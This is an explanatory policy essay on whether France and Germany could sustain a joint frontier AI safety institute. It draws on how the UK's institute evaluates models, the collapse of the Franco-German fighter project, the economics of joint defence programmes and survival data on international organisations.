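# Can Two Governments Sustain a Joint Frontier AI Safety Institution? Lessons from Franco-German Co-development

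## The question and the institutions involved

In June 2026 France and Germany abandoned the fighter jet they had been planning together since 2017. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) reported on 8 June that President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz saw no way out of months of deadlock over the €100 billion project. The German government formally decided to found an AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI) the same day, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026). On 17 July the two cabinets met at Brühl, near Cologne, and agreed that DE-AISI and its French counterpart, INESIA, would work together.

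An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without any power to regulate. In July, the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) promised that the French and German institutes would share best practices and exchange knowledge and expertise, but its text includes no budget, joint staff or plan to test a model together. The ministers referred to "INESIA and its German counterpart", though the German institute was not formally founded until 31 August. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a core team from the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency was at work by early August and already in contact with French and British colleagues.

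Could the two governments go further, and set up and sustain a joint body that tests the most capable AI models or does safety research on them? Much depends on why the fighter failed. If two sovereign governments with different needs cannot share control for long, a joint AI body would have the same problem. If the problem came from building an aircraft, which required a single design and work for factories in both countries, a testing institute might avoid it because it makes nothing to sell. The German Federal Government's *Working together to build a secure Europe* (2026) attributed the aircraft's end to "industrial failure", which favours the second explanation, though a government that had just announced new projects with the same partner had reason to prefer it. Rinke also reported that the two sides had widely differing requirements for the aircraft, and these differences were between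 the states as well as their firms.

### How an AI safety institute works

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025. Before the change, it published a fairly full account of its routine, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which presents parts of the scheme as an ideal the institute had yet to reach.

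Staff start work before any model arrives. They choose models that will probably match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power spent on training as a rough guide. They trace how a capability could lead to damage, such as how coding skill could help someone attack critical infrastructure, and write tests for the steps along that path. They also measure how people and publicly available models perform on the same tests, and draft the report in advance. This preparation saves time later, when the developer's release date may be only days away.

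Next, the institute needs access to the model. In Britain this depends on developers' goodwill. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that they can withdraw access whenever they like, and that the institute can neither demand information nor stop a release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can only query the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access opens the whole system and lets the tester train it further. UK AISI's requests do not fit neatly into these levels. It asks for a version that the developer has trained to be helpful but not to refuse, a way to switch the safeguards off, and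 an interface for training the model on specific tasks. Refusals get in the way of testing because, if a model refuses a question about nerve agents, the tester still does not know whether it could have answered.

The institute then tests the model's capabilities. In the cheapest tests, the model answers large sets of questions, and a second AI model grades the answers against marking guides written by experts. Staff also run the model as an agent with software tools on tasks such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. If the results look worrying, specialists probe the model by hand. In the most expensive studies, people attempt a task with the model's help, and the institute compares their results with those of people using an ordinary internet search.

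Safeguard tests check whether the public version's refusals and filters withstand adversarial prompts and other attacks. A developer that learns which attacks succeeded can fix the gaps before release.

UK AISI estimated that a light, automated round of testing would take one to two weeks, including quality checks and the report, and that a full examination with outside experts would take several weeks. According to Charnock and colleagues, it had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which is too short even for the light round by its own estimate.

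In the last step, the institute reports its findings to the developer, ideally before release, and the developer decides what to do about them. The findings also inform the institute's work with national security agencies and counterparts abroad, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Deciding what should follow a serious finding is harder, and Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, counted it among the consequential choices Berlin still has to make. A body backed by two governments would need an answer that both accept, including a rule on whether they learn of the finding at the same time.

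Access may also depend on someone other than the tester and the developer. The US government had asked companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share unreleased models with UK AISI, and dropped the request only in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relied on a Telegraph report. A Franco-German body that wanted to test American models would likewise need consent from a state or firm outside the partnership.

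Computing power is less of an obstacle than one might expect, as long as the model stays on the developer's servers and the developer's chips do most of the computation. An institute would need a secure data centre if it wanted to hold a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or study large models with freely downloadable weights. Sharing costs between two states makes the most obvious sense for such a data centre.

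Staff are harder to share. An institute needs people whom AI companies also want to hire, and some of them must hold security clearance because a detailed account of how an attack might work is dangerous. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, asked for a law exempting DE-AISI from the *Besserstellungsverbot*, the rule that keeps publicly funded bodies from paying their staff better than the federal government pays its own. It also wanted the institute to gain access to classified material in time, and a single ministry to be clearly in charge so that decisions are made quickly. A binational institution would have to reconcile two pay systems and two sets of secrecy rules, and no single ministry could be in charge of it.

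Secrecy also protects the companies. UK AISI gives each main developer and each pre-release test a code name and admits only staff on a list of names. These precautions are reasonable. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that next-word probabilities alone can reveal a model's size and design, and they warn that an evaluator who reviews several companies may carry know-how from one to another. RUSI (2026), a London defence think tank, held workshops that matched types of access to closed models with their risks and possible safeguards. Developers would presumably worry more about leaks if a second state's officials joined the list.

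### Five forms of cooperation between two states

Two governments that want to do such work together can choose from at least five arrangements, which differ most clearly in what happens when one side withdraws.

An agreement between national bodies, such as the July 2026 clause on INESIA and DE-AISI, leaves each institute with its own staff, money and legal basis. If one partner loses interest, the other still has a complete institute. This independence also makes the arrangement easy to neglect, because both institutes can keep working if the exchanges stop.

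In a joint programme, states design and pay for one thing together within a limited time. For weapons, this is usually called co-development. One example is the Main Ground Combat System (MGCS), a tank project that France and Germany launched in 2017. In July 2026 the Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026) gave it the goal of a research programme that ends in a proof of concept. If its partners leave, the remaining state holds part of a design and must pay for the rest or drop it. The nearest equivalent in AI safety would be a set of tests that both states write and own.

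A jointly owned company can survive an owner's departure because the owner can sell its shares. KNDS, which grew out of the German tank maker KMW and the French firm Nexter, is moving towards this form. The Defence and Security Council described the two states as "future co-shareholders with equal rights" who will decide together when to list the company on the stock exchange. Shareholders normally want a company to make sales, so an AI testing body with a commercial owner would face awkward questions about whom it works for.

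France and Germany founded their joint defence research laboratory at Saint-Louis in Alsace by treaty in 1958. It is a full binational institution, a standing body that the two states own, fund and govern together, with its own staff and legal basis. A government that wants to leave has to do so openly, under the treaty's terms, and say what will happen to the staff and buildings. Neglect can leave the laboratory short of resources but does not close it.

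In a joint inspection agency, the partners check on each other. Argentina and Brazil set one up in 1991, called ABACC, to confirm that neither country diverts nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors from each country visit the other's sites. Leaving is difficult because it would suggest that the departing country had something to hide. This model assumes that each side has something the other wants to verify, which for frontier AI describes the United States and China better than France and Germany.

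An institution's name is a poor guide to its form. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Inria, the French institute for digital science, signed up to a French-German Center on AI on 18 June 2026, after the fighter project ended and before the July agreement. The plan includes dedicated offices at the partners' own locations and a shared "Project Factory" open to others. On that description, the center is closer to an agreement between national bodies than to the laboratory at Saint-Louis.

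### The treaties and the councils

The framework for this cooperation is older than any of the projects. Charles de Gaulle and Konrad Adenauer signed the Élysée Treaty in January 1963. Much of it sets a schedule of meetings, at least twice a year for the leaders and every three months for the foreign and defence ministers. It also called for joint work on armaments from the design stage. The Aachen Treaty, which Macron and Angela Merkel signed on 22 January 2019, added a pledge of mutual aid against armed attack and an article on research and digital policy that mentions AI. That year the two governments also declared that they would build a joint AI research network, according to the annexes to a later roadmap (French Ministry of Higher Education and Research, 2025).

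The two governments do most of their joint work through two regular meetings. The Ministerial Council brings both cabinets together and held its 26th session at Brühl in July 2026. The Defence and Security Council, which dates from 1988, met the same day at the Nörvenich air base. According to the Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026), the leaders wanted to get past the tensions over the fighter, and the scheduled meetings were an occasion to do so. They also set up a regular dialogue between the German state secretary for armaments and the head of the French arms procurement agency.

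The framework is good at producing commitments quickly. The Ministerial Council's conclusions cover topics ranging from satellite frequencies to car emissions and the age at which children may use social media, and the passage on AI safety is three sentences long. The passage is evidence that both governments wanted to be seen cooperating on AI safety, but only weak evidence that either has set aside money or people for it.

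### What counts as durable

Durability is easy to claim, so it needs checks that an outsider can run against budgets, founding texts and news reports. A partnership counts as durable if it passes all five of these:

| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Still operating | Staff at work and results within the past year |
| Still funded by both | A payment in each state's current budget |
| Still doing its original task | Present work that matches the founding text |
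| Survived a change of government | A new governing party in at least one of the states since the founding |
| Survived a serious dispute | A quarrel that reached ministers or halted work, after which work resumed |

The joint fighter passed the fourth check, since Merkel launched it with Macron and it outlasted both her chancellorship and that of her successor, Olaf Scholz. It failed the fifth check. The Franco-German Youth Office, which the two states created in 1963, has connected more than ten million young people and is about to absorb the Citizens' Fund that the Aachen Treaty set up. Its longevity is impressive, but youth exchange seldom gives ministers a reason to quarrel, so it is limited evidence about whether a body that handles company secrets and security findings would last.

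Age alone would be a misleading measure, though a much simpler one, because a name can outlast its project and an institution's tasks can change. Officials wanted to keep the title Future Combat Air System for the remaining parts of the fighter project, chiefly a secure data network, so that Macron would not have to declare the whole project dead. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts two shifts in UK AISI's mandate in 15 months, from AI safety broadly conceived towards national security.

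The American institute still exists, but it has changed even more visibly. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and now apparently goes by the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is an independent division of the Commerce Department, yet its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

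The end of a joint programme is not always a failure. A co-development programme is supposed to stop once it delivers its product, and stopping a hopeless one early saves money for something better. For a testing body, staying open without being able to do its job may be worse than closing. If it kept its building and staff but lost access to new models, the public could go on believing that somebody was checking those models.

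## What theory predicts about a partnership of two states

A joint body can fail those checks even when both governments would save money by keeping it. Economists identified most of the reasons by studying weapons programmes, so many examples below involve aircraft.

### Sharing the bill

Designing a complicated system costs about the same whether one country uses it or ten do, so two governments that need the same system can split the cost of one design instead of each paying for its own. The Cour des comptes' *La coopération européenne en matière d'armement* (2018), a report by France's national audit office, calls this the main financial gain from cooperation.

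Cooperation also adds costs, such as extra meetings, duplicated administration and changes to suit each partner. In 1976 a French official named Delpeche proposed a rule of thumb for them: the total cost of development grows with the square root of the number of partners. If one state would pay C alone, n partners together pay C × √n, and each pays C ÷ √n when they split the bill equally. Delpeche thought that development time grows more slowly, with the cube root. For a project that would cost one state 10 (billion euros, say) and take it 10 years, the two rules give these figures:

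| Partners | Joint bill | Each pays | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 15.9 |

Most of the gain comes from having one partner. In a partnership of two, each state saves 2.9. A third state saves the first two another 1.3 each, and a fourth saves them 0.8 more each.

Admiral Édouard Guillaud, then head of the French armed forces, did the same arithmetic in a parliamentary committee hearing published in the Assemblée nationale's *La conduite des programmes d'armement en coopération* (2013). He added that the partners must split the bill fairly, which does not always happen, and that this matters a great deal to countries like France that often drive such projects. Under the square-root rule, a state that pays 71% of a two-partner bill saves nothing, because 71% of the joint cost of 14.1 is about 10, the cost of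 going alone.

Disputes can also wipe out the saving. If they raise the joint cost from 14.1 to 20, each partner pays 10, the same as it would have paid alone, and probably waits longer. Cooperation then makes sense only if neither state could have found the 10 alone, or if both value working together for other reasons.

These figures are illustrations, not a basis for budgeting. Delpeche's formulas are popular with defence economists but have no empirical validation, according to *Organisational Complexity of the Eurofighter Typhoon Collaborative Supply Chain* (Matthews and Al-Saadi, 2021). They also cover only development. The European Commission's *Magnitude of the Cost Structure of Defence Research and Development Programmes* (2018), a study by outside researchers, put development at 25% to 30% of the cost of acquiring a combat aircraft and 10% to 15% for armoured vehicles. If development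 is a quarter of the total cost, saving 29% on it cuts the total by about 7%, before any gain from longer production runs. For satellites, which governments buy in very small numbers, the development share is about 60%.

A set of tests for AI models is at the far end of this scale, because copying it costs almost nothing once somebody has written it. Two states can therefore gain more, relative to what they spend, from sharing tests than from sharing tanks, although the sums are far smaller.

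### Dividing the work

A state that helps fund a joint project usually wants its own firms to do part of the work. Under juste retour ("fair return"), each state's industry gets work in proportion to what the state pays. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain used this rule for their joint fighter, the Eurofighter Typhoon. In 1985 they set the shares according to how many aircraft each planned to buy, which gave Britain 37.5% and Germany 30%. Britain later cut its order from 232 aircraft to 160 and Germany cut its order from 180 to 143, but the shares did not change. Basing fixed shares on planned orders gives a government good reason to announce a large order early and reduce it later.

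The workshare rule raises costs most directly when it excludes the cheapest supplier. Matthews and Al-Saadi report that the British firm GEC offered to develop the Typhoon's flight control system alone, to the required standard and for far less money, but lost to a consortium because of the workshare requirements. For the pilot's head-up display, firms at three sites abroad made subsystems from British drawings and sent them to Britain for assembly and testing. Under the rule, a programme can also end up paying a firm to learn what another firm already knows. Bellais (2023) gives the engine of the A400M military transport plane as an example in *The future of cooperative programs in Europe, paradox of a hybrid market*.

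Separate assembly lines also raise production costs. Workers get faster with repetition, and in the model that Matthews and Al-Saadi cite, the labour needed for one aircraft falls by 20% each time total output doubles. If two partners split production equally between two lines, each line builds half as many aircraft, and its last aircraft takes 25% more labour than the last one on a single line would (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25).

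Governments know that proportional return (juste retour) is inefficient, but they insist on it for fairly sensible reasons. HCSP's *Industrie de défense européenne* (2026), a paper from the French government's planning commission, concedes that the rule makes cooperation politically acceptable and that a second production site is useful if an enemy attacks the first. It recommends balancing work against payments over several programmes and several years. The European procurement agency OCCAR has a rule of this kind, which the economist Alexandre Giorgi describes as an attempt to overcome the inefficiencies of juste retour. Under such a rule, a state that accepts less work today must trust its partner to make up the difference later.

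### Promises without a court

No contract can cover everything that might happen over twenty years. Economists call such contracts incomplete, and inside one country a court can settle what the text left open. Hartley, in *The Economics of Smart Defense*, points out that no equivalent court exists to enforce contracts between states. A treaty can provide for arbitration, but an arbitrator cannot make a parliament vote money. The HCSP paper similarly argues that contracts for arms programmes do not always prevent delays, overruns or deadlock, so the partners' reliability becomes essential. Its example is again the A400M, for which governments' plans in 1998 added up to about 290 aircraft, the 2003 contract covered 180, and the final figure was 170.

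Once a partner has spent money it cannot recover, the other partner can exploit gaps in the contract to demand better terms, a problem economists call hold-up. Suppose France and Germany share the project from the table and owe 7.1 each. France has already paid 5 for components that are useless without the German half. Finishing the project as agreed would cost France another 2.1, while starting again alone would cost 10. If France wants the product at almost any price, Germany could demand up to 7.9 more than agreed before starting again became cheaper for France. If France could reuse 4 of the 5 in a national project, starting again would cost only 6, and the most Germany could extract would fall to 3.9.

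A sensible partner expects this and protects itself early. It may insist on keeping the crucial technology at home, refuse to share designs, or pay for a national backup. Each precaution is reasonable on its own, but together they recreate the duplication that cooperation was supposed to remove. When both partners have sunk money into the project, each can threaten the other, and deadlock is the more likely result.

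The same sunk money can also hold a partnership together. A state's promise to stay is credible when leaving would be worse for it than staying, so the money it would lose by leaving makes the promise more believable. Pressure from partners can have the same effect. Heuninckx (2008), in *A Primer to Collaborative Defence Procurement in Europe*, notes that partners press one another not to withdraw, whereas a government can cancel a purely national programme more easily. Bellais describes cases in which officials understate a joint programme's risks and costs to get it started, and its international status later protects it from budget cuts.

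Making a joint body hard to cancel therefore involves a trade-off. If the two states' contributions are useless apart, both have strong reasons to stay, but each has more opportunities to extract concessions from the other. If each contribution is useful alone, neither state can extract concessions, but either can leave with little loss.

*Efficiency of Joint Enterprises with Internal Bargaining* (2008) formally models firms that bargain over their shares of a joint project's costs and profits. The paper concludes that, when the partners can observe each other's effort, the direct influence on whether the arrangement lasts is whether the net return on their combined effort is larger or smaller than the sum of their separate returns. The project's gross efficiency does not directly determine the outcome. Two institutes that run nearly identical tests on the same AI model would do badly by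 that standard, even if each one works well.

### The second bargaining table

The discussion so far has treated each state as a single person with a single budget. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains both with a foreign counterpart and with parliament, ministries, companies and voters at home. He called the agreements that would win approval at home a country's win-set. Two governments can make a lasting deal only where their win-sets overlap.

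Suppose the French parliament would pay at most 55% of a joint institute's budget and the German parliament at most 50%. Both would accept any French share between 50% and 55%. If a new German coalition will pay only 40%, France would have to pay 60%, and no deal is possible even though both leaders still want one. Putnam called this involuntary defection, as distinct from a leader's deliberate decision to break a promise. A narrow win-set can also be an advantage, since a negotiator who can truthfully say "my parliament will never accept this" may get a better offer. If both negotiators use this tactic, they may fail to reach a deal.

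At the domestic table in defence, Hartley lists officials who want larger budgets, contractors who want more profit than open competition would allow, and politicians who want votes. A testing institute has fewer contractors to please. But the German pay rule from which Bitkom wants DE-AISI exempted would still apply, so German negotiators might be able to accept a French offer of higher salaries for joint staff only after a change in the law. The French AI developer Mistral would also have strong reason to lobby if a joint body planned to publish an unfavourable result about one of Mistral's models.

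### Two votes and two exits

These difficulties arise in any partnership, but having exactly two partners makes some of them worse. Three equal partners can decide by majority, but with two, any rule that lets a decision pass over one partner's objection gives control to the other. Two equal partners therefore each have a veto, even if the treaty does not call it one.

Suppose each partner objects to one proposal in ten, independently of the others. If two partners must agree, 81% of proposals pass, compared with 97% if three partners decide by majority vote. A pair can soften the problem by giving each state the final word in different fields, appointing an independent director or rotating the chair, but each of these requires both states to accept losing sometimes. Bellais makes a related point about European weapons programmes, where no government is first among equals and so nobody leads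 on the buyers' side. In the F-35 fighter programme, by contrast, the United States is powerful enough to impose decisions on its partners.

The other special feature of a pair is that one departure ends it. If each partner has a 5% chance of leaving in any given year, the chance that both stay through one year is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The chance that both stay for 20 years is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. If each partner's yearly chance of leaving falls to 2.5%, the chance that both stay for 20 years rises to about 36%.

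The 5% is invented, so the 13% is no forecast for France and Germany. What the calculation does show is how quickly small yearly risks add up, and the result depends on several assumptions:

- *One exit ends everything.* This matters most. If three partners each have the same 5% risk and any two can carry on, the chance that at least two remain after 20 years is 29%. If any exit ends the three-way partnership, it is only 5%. The 29% is a little generous, because the remaining partners' bills rise when one leaves, which could push them out too.
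- *Independence.* If the two partners only ever left in the same year, the 20-year figure would be 36%. If they never did, it would be 12%, close to the original result. In practice one side's doubts probably encourage the other's, and a shared threat may keep both in.
- *A constant risk.* New partnerships may be more fragile than old ones. With a 10% yearly risk per partner for five years and 1% afterwards, the chance of surviving all 20 years is 26%. A partnership that has already survived the first five has a 74% chance of completing the rest.

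The last case is a reason to be cautious about drawing lessons from old institutions. Laboratories that have lasted for decades are the ones that survived the dangerous years, so someone who looks only at them could easily underestimate the risk to a new one.

### The case for keeping it to two

Three partners look safer on these numbers, but only if they accept majority voting, which states rarely do on matters close to security. In the Typhoon programme, the joint steering committee had to decide unanimously, so Spain, with 13% of the work, had the same veto as Britain. If each partner objects to one proposal in ten, 81% of proposals pass unanimously with two partners but only 66% with four, so agreement is easiest between two when states insist on a veto.

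A pair also has only one relationship to manage, while four partners have six. Matthews and Al-Saadi report that Typhoon's partner companies planned 585 meetings in one year and held 796, and that committee sessions often drew up to 60 people. Guillaud told the committee that the number of partners largely determines how complicated a programme becomes, and he wanted to keep that number low. Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, judged that two-nation projects can be efficient but found no evidence that extra partners lengthen development. That finding counts against both Guillaud's view and Delpeche's cube root.

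A partnership of two states can admit others later. Economists call something a club good if many members can use it at once and the club can exclude outsiders. Hartley compares shared military equipment to golf and tennis clubs, whose members could not afford the facilities alone. The founders of a club can agree on demanding rules while there are only two of them, then admit newcomers who accept those rules and pay a fee. If France and Germany had already spent 14.1 on a set of tests, a third state could pay 4.7, a third of the bill, for full use of them. Each founder's cost would fall from 7.1 to 4.7, and the newcomer would avoid paying 10 to write its own tests.

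Starting with two states and adding others works as long as the partnership does not grow too large. Any number of governments can use the same test, but they would have to share the few specialists who can probe a model by hand. Each new member also means that more people know a developer's secrets. If every new member receives a full veto, the founders can no longer decide quickly, which was the appeal of starting small. Associate membership, with access to results but no vote on the rules, would keep decisions quick, though a large state might find it insulting.

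### What the record should show

These arguments lead to predictions that can be tested against history. Quarrels should be worst where partners design one product for sale, and should peak when they choose a lead company and production sites, because those choices are hard to reverse and determine who benefits for decades. Programmes with one clear lead contractor should do better. HCSP recommends such a leader and warns that the partners must then accept an unequal division of responsibility. If programmes with a single leader break down just as often, the problem is probably between the governments themselves.

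Exchanges between separate national institutes should fade more often than they collapse in public, with fewer visits and fewer shared results after the minister who signed the agreement has gone. The two states should argue for a long time over where to put an expensive shared facility, but once built it should last, because a state that leaves loses access to something it has paid for. The host state would have the stronger position in any later dispute.

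A shared finding should be easier to divide than a shared product because it is what economists call non-rival. Two governments cannot both have the same factory, but both can know that a particular model gives useful help to someone making a pathogen, without either knowing less. There are also no exports to fight over. The partners still have to divide the jobs, the director's post and the building, so juste retour could return through the budget even when the results are free to both. The prediction holds if joint research bodies have quarrelled much more about money and location than about who may use their results. Patents would be an exception, because a patented finding can earn money and behaves much like a product.

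Some findings are also harder to share because the two governments may want to use them in incompatible ways. Suppose a joint team discovers that a model can exploit an unknown flaw in widely used software. One government may want to warn the software's maker at once, while the other's intelligence service may want to keep the flaw secret and use it. Both governments can know about the flaw, but if one discloses it, the other can no longer keep it secret. Two states should therefore find it easiest to share testing methods and basic research, harder to share results about a company based in one of them, and hardest to share discoveries that either could use for spying.

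## What statistics on joint programmes and international bodies show

### Cost and delay in joint programmes

A few British estimates allow a rough check of the square-root rule. They come from *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001), a report for which the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, surveyed the managers of all 64 defence equipment programmes that the country was running with other states. For five programmes, it also found the costs forecast at the time of approval for joint development and for a national alternative. The table shows the total joint cost to all partners, with the national alternative set at 100.

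| Programme | Partners | Joint cost forecast | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACER armoured vehicle | 2 | 141 | 141 |
| Merlin helicopter | 2 | 143 | 141 |
| Tornado aircraft | 3 | 161 | 173 |
| Common New Generation Frigate | 3 | 179 | 173 |
| Eurofighter | 4 | 196 | 200 |

The figures fit the rule closely, but they are forecasts, and officials who knew the rule may have used it to produce them. The auditors themselves warned that nobody can establish how reliable an estimate is for an option the government never took up.

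Costs after approval are better documented. Joint development programmes ran a net £1.3 billion over budget, and managers attributed £145 million of that to cooperation. The auditors put this share at 2%, but £145 million is 11% of £1.3 billion. Either share is small, and £100 million of the £145 million came from redefining the Eurofighter because Germany was worried about its cost. Cooperation seems to raise costs mainly at the start, in ways officials can foresee.

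Delay was harder to foresee. The 36 joint programmes that Britain was still developing or buying had slipped by an average of 28 months, of which managers attributed 11 to cooperation. Problems with how companies had organised the work added 78 months of delay across six programmes. Waiting for partners to commit to the next phase, or to find money for it, added 110 months across seven. A testing institute would avoid most of the problems with companies but would still have to wait for two governments to renew its funding. Hartley and Braddon found no evidence that extra partners lengthen development. That is consistent with the 11 months attributed to cooperation, because a programme may lose time by having any partner at all and little more by adding a third.

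The French evidence is similar. The Cour des comptes examined six European programmes and found that late delivery was more common than overspending on development. Only the A400M transport plane had serious trouble with both. Partners paid more than €8 billion towards developing the A400M and two helicopters, the Tiger and the NH90. Without partners, France would have had to find that money itself or do without the aircraft. However, the auditors measured delays from the start of development, which leaves out the roughly fifteen years that governments spent discussing the NH90 beforehand. Their overrun figures also leave out the cost of specification changes, some of which partners may have caused.

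Those figures also cast doubt on the idea, which Bellais described, that international status shields a programme from budget cuts. The protection apparently depends on the government. France reduced its orders in three of the four programmes for which the Cour des comptes lists them, including a cut from 17 frigates to 8. Italy, France's partner on the frigates, kept its order of ten, and the auditors thought the joint programme was one reason.

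All these comparisons need a price for the national version, and almost nobody knows it. Britain came close to having one in 1999, when it left the Common New Generation Frigate programme with France and Italy and planned its own destroyer. The Ministry of Defence had estimated in 1995 that cooperation on the ship could save up to £250 million. After the split, it expected each national ship to cost 8% less to build than the joint one, but only because it had lowered the requirements for the ship's entry into service, so the two prices were for different ships.

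Governments also tend to share projects they cannot afford alone, which are usually the hardest and might have run late under any management. The British survey has two further biases, with opposite effects. It covered programmes that existed in January 1999, so it missed those that had already collapsed. It was also more likely to include slow programmes, because they stay open longer.

Joint programmes can run into trouble even when only one state is involved. *Do Joint Fighter Programs Save Money?* (Lorell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2013), a study by the research organisation RAND, examined aircraft that the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps developed together. It compared 11 such programmes with programmes run by a single service and found no evidence that common designs had saved money, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Sharing brought some savings, but these were too small to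 offset the extra growth in the cost of developing and buying the aircraft, according to Defense Daily's *RAND Questions Value of Joint Fighter Programs*. RAND advised the Pentagon to avoid joint fighters unless the services' requirements were identical and stable.

A separate American dataset gives a similar result. Horowitz (2016), in *Discussion*, describes 214 programmes begun between 1970 and 2012, 44 of them joint. The joint programmes had more problems, though most measures lacked data for some programmes.

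The three American services answer to one president and draw on one defence budget, so sovereignty cannot explain their difficulties. A single design for users with different needs appears to be expensive even within one country. This supports the more hopeful reading of the Franco-German fighter's failure, because an aircraft can have only one weight, whereas two governments that want different AI tests can run both sets. The American studies do not show that sovereignty is harmless, though, since two states might have the services' problems and others as well.

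Newer programmes may turn out differently. An expert witness at the House of Commons cautioned against comparing the cost of past joint aircraft with that of GCAP, the fighter that Britain, Italy and Japan are developing, because its leaders intend to run it differently and much faster. This is still only a plan, and the earlier programmes also had ambitious schedules.

### Research is a better bargain than weapons

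The National Audit Office also looked at joint defence research, which is closer to what an AI safety body would do. Britain spent about £42 million a year on joint research programmes and valued the technology it received at about £200 million, roughly five times as much. The ministry valued the information it gained by exchanging research results with other states at £280 million a year, for little more than the cost of distributing it.

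These values are the judgements of the ministry's own experts, and cost sharing alone could produce the five-to-one figure. If five states pay equal shares of a project and all receive the results, each gets five times what it paid, even if the project is no more efficient than a national one. Two equal partners would each get twice what they paid. Most of the exchanged information was background knowledge, which is useful but seldom decisive.

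Shared research facilities did worse. The auditors found only a few, and those, such as a European wind tunnel and a NATO research ship, tended to be underused. France and Germany should therefore be fairly confident about exchanging test methods but more careful about a shared data centre, because the saving disappears if the equipment stands idle.

### How long international organisations live

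Political scientists have counted how many international organisations survive, which does not show whether they are good value. They use survival analysis, which estimates how an organisation's risk of ending varies with its age and other characteristics. The method counts organisations that still exist as having lasted at least until now, rather than leaving them out or treating them as having just ended.

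*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) has the broadest count. Of 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, but this figure understates how long organisations typically last because it leaves out the survivors. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) uses a smaller sample that includes both defunct and surviving organisations, and puts the median lifespan at about 65 years.

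Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's figures give a rough base rate for new bodies. Forty-seven of the 561, or 8%, died within ten years, and about 20% died within twenty. The 20% is slightly too low, because some of the bodies had not yet existed for twenty years by 2015. For a two-state body to have the same 80% chance of reaching its twentieth year, each partner's yearly chance of leaving would have to be about 0.6%. The 5% in the earlier illustration looks pessimistic by comparison.

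But that record covers only organisations with at least three member states, so the Saint-Louis laboratory, the Franco-German Youth Office and ABACC are not in either dataset. Debre and Dijkstra count an organisation as dead once its membership falls below three. A body with many members can also survive losing one. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which uses data on withdrawals from 1815 to 2014, reports that a single departure can make no difference to an organisation's lifespan, while several raise the risk of death. When a regional power leaves, its departure can prompt reforms that strengthen the organisation. A two-member institution could not recover this way, because one departure would leave only one government.

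Parts of an organisation often survive after it ends. Of the 218 bodies that had ended, 61 had a successor and 40 merged with another organisation or became part of one. Another 58 were formally dissolved, and 48 fell into disuse. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) examined 26 major organisations that had ended and found that the legal arrangements or assets of 21 continued in other bodies. If a Franco-German institute closed, its tests might well survive, particularly if both national institutes had copies.

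### Which features go with a long life

Debre and Dijkstra tracked a sample of 150 organisations, spread across regions and policy fields, from 1815 to 2014. By 2014, 89 still existed, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced and 9 had joined other organisations. They found that staff numbers had the strongest link with survival. In the three models that combine all their explanations, a body with more than 50 permanent staff was between a tenth and a quarter as likely to die in any given year as a smaller one. Only four large bodies in the sample died, among them the League of Nations.

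Debre and Dijkstra suggest that a large staff can broker compromises between members, find new tasks and lobby for money. Causation may also run the other way, since governments hire more people for organisations they already intend to keep, and the two researchers leave that question open. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had failed. If the literature mentioned an organisation but gave no sign of a sizeable staff, the researchers classed it as small. Some failed organisations may therefore count as small because they left few records, which would exaggerate the benefit of size. The estimates are also imprecise. In one of the models, the standard error is compatible with a large organisation facing anything from 2% to 59% of a small one's risk.

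The two studies agree on some other features and disagree on several:

| Feature | Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | Debre and Dijkstra |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Not tested | More than 50 staff: much lower risk of death |
| Mandate | Broad mandates last longer; technical bodies outlast security bodies | Single-task bodies become more vulnerable with age |
| Membership | Large, varied or global membership helps | Number of members makes no clear difference |
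| Exit and amendment clauses | Not tested | No clear difference |
| Majority voting | Not tested | Riskier in the first ten years, safer later |
| War and upheaval | Strong link with deaths | War between members makes no clear difference |

The finding on mandates is hard to apply to an AI testing body, because its work is technical but its purpose is partly security. Technical organisations tend to survive wars and crises, and those that close often do so in peacetime with a successor ready. Security organisations more often end in an upheaval that removes their reason to exist, and usually nothing replaces them. A narrow mandate to test models for a few dangers would probably be easier to agree on at the start but harder to keep relevant as the technology changed.

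Surprisingly, exit and amendment clauses were not linked to longer survival, although negotiators write them to help treaties survive bad times. But about three-quarters of the organisations had such clauses, which left little variation to study. The result is therefore weak evidence that a Franco-German treaty could do without them.

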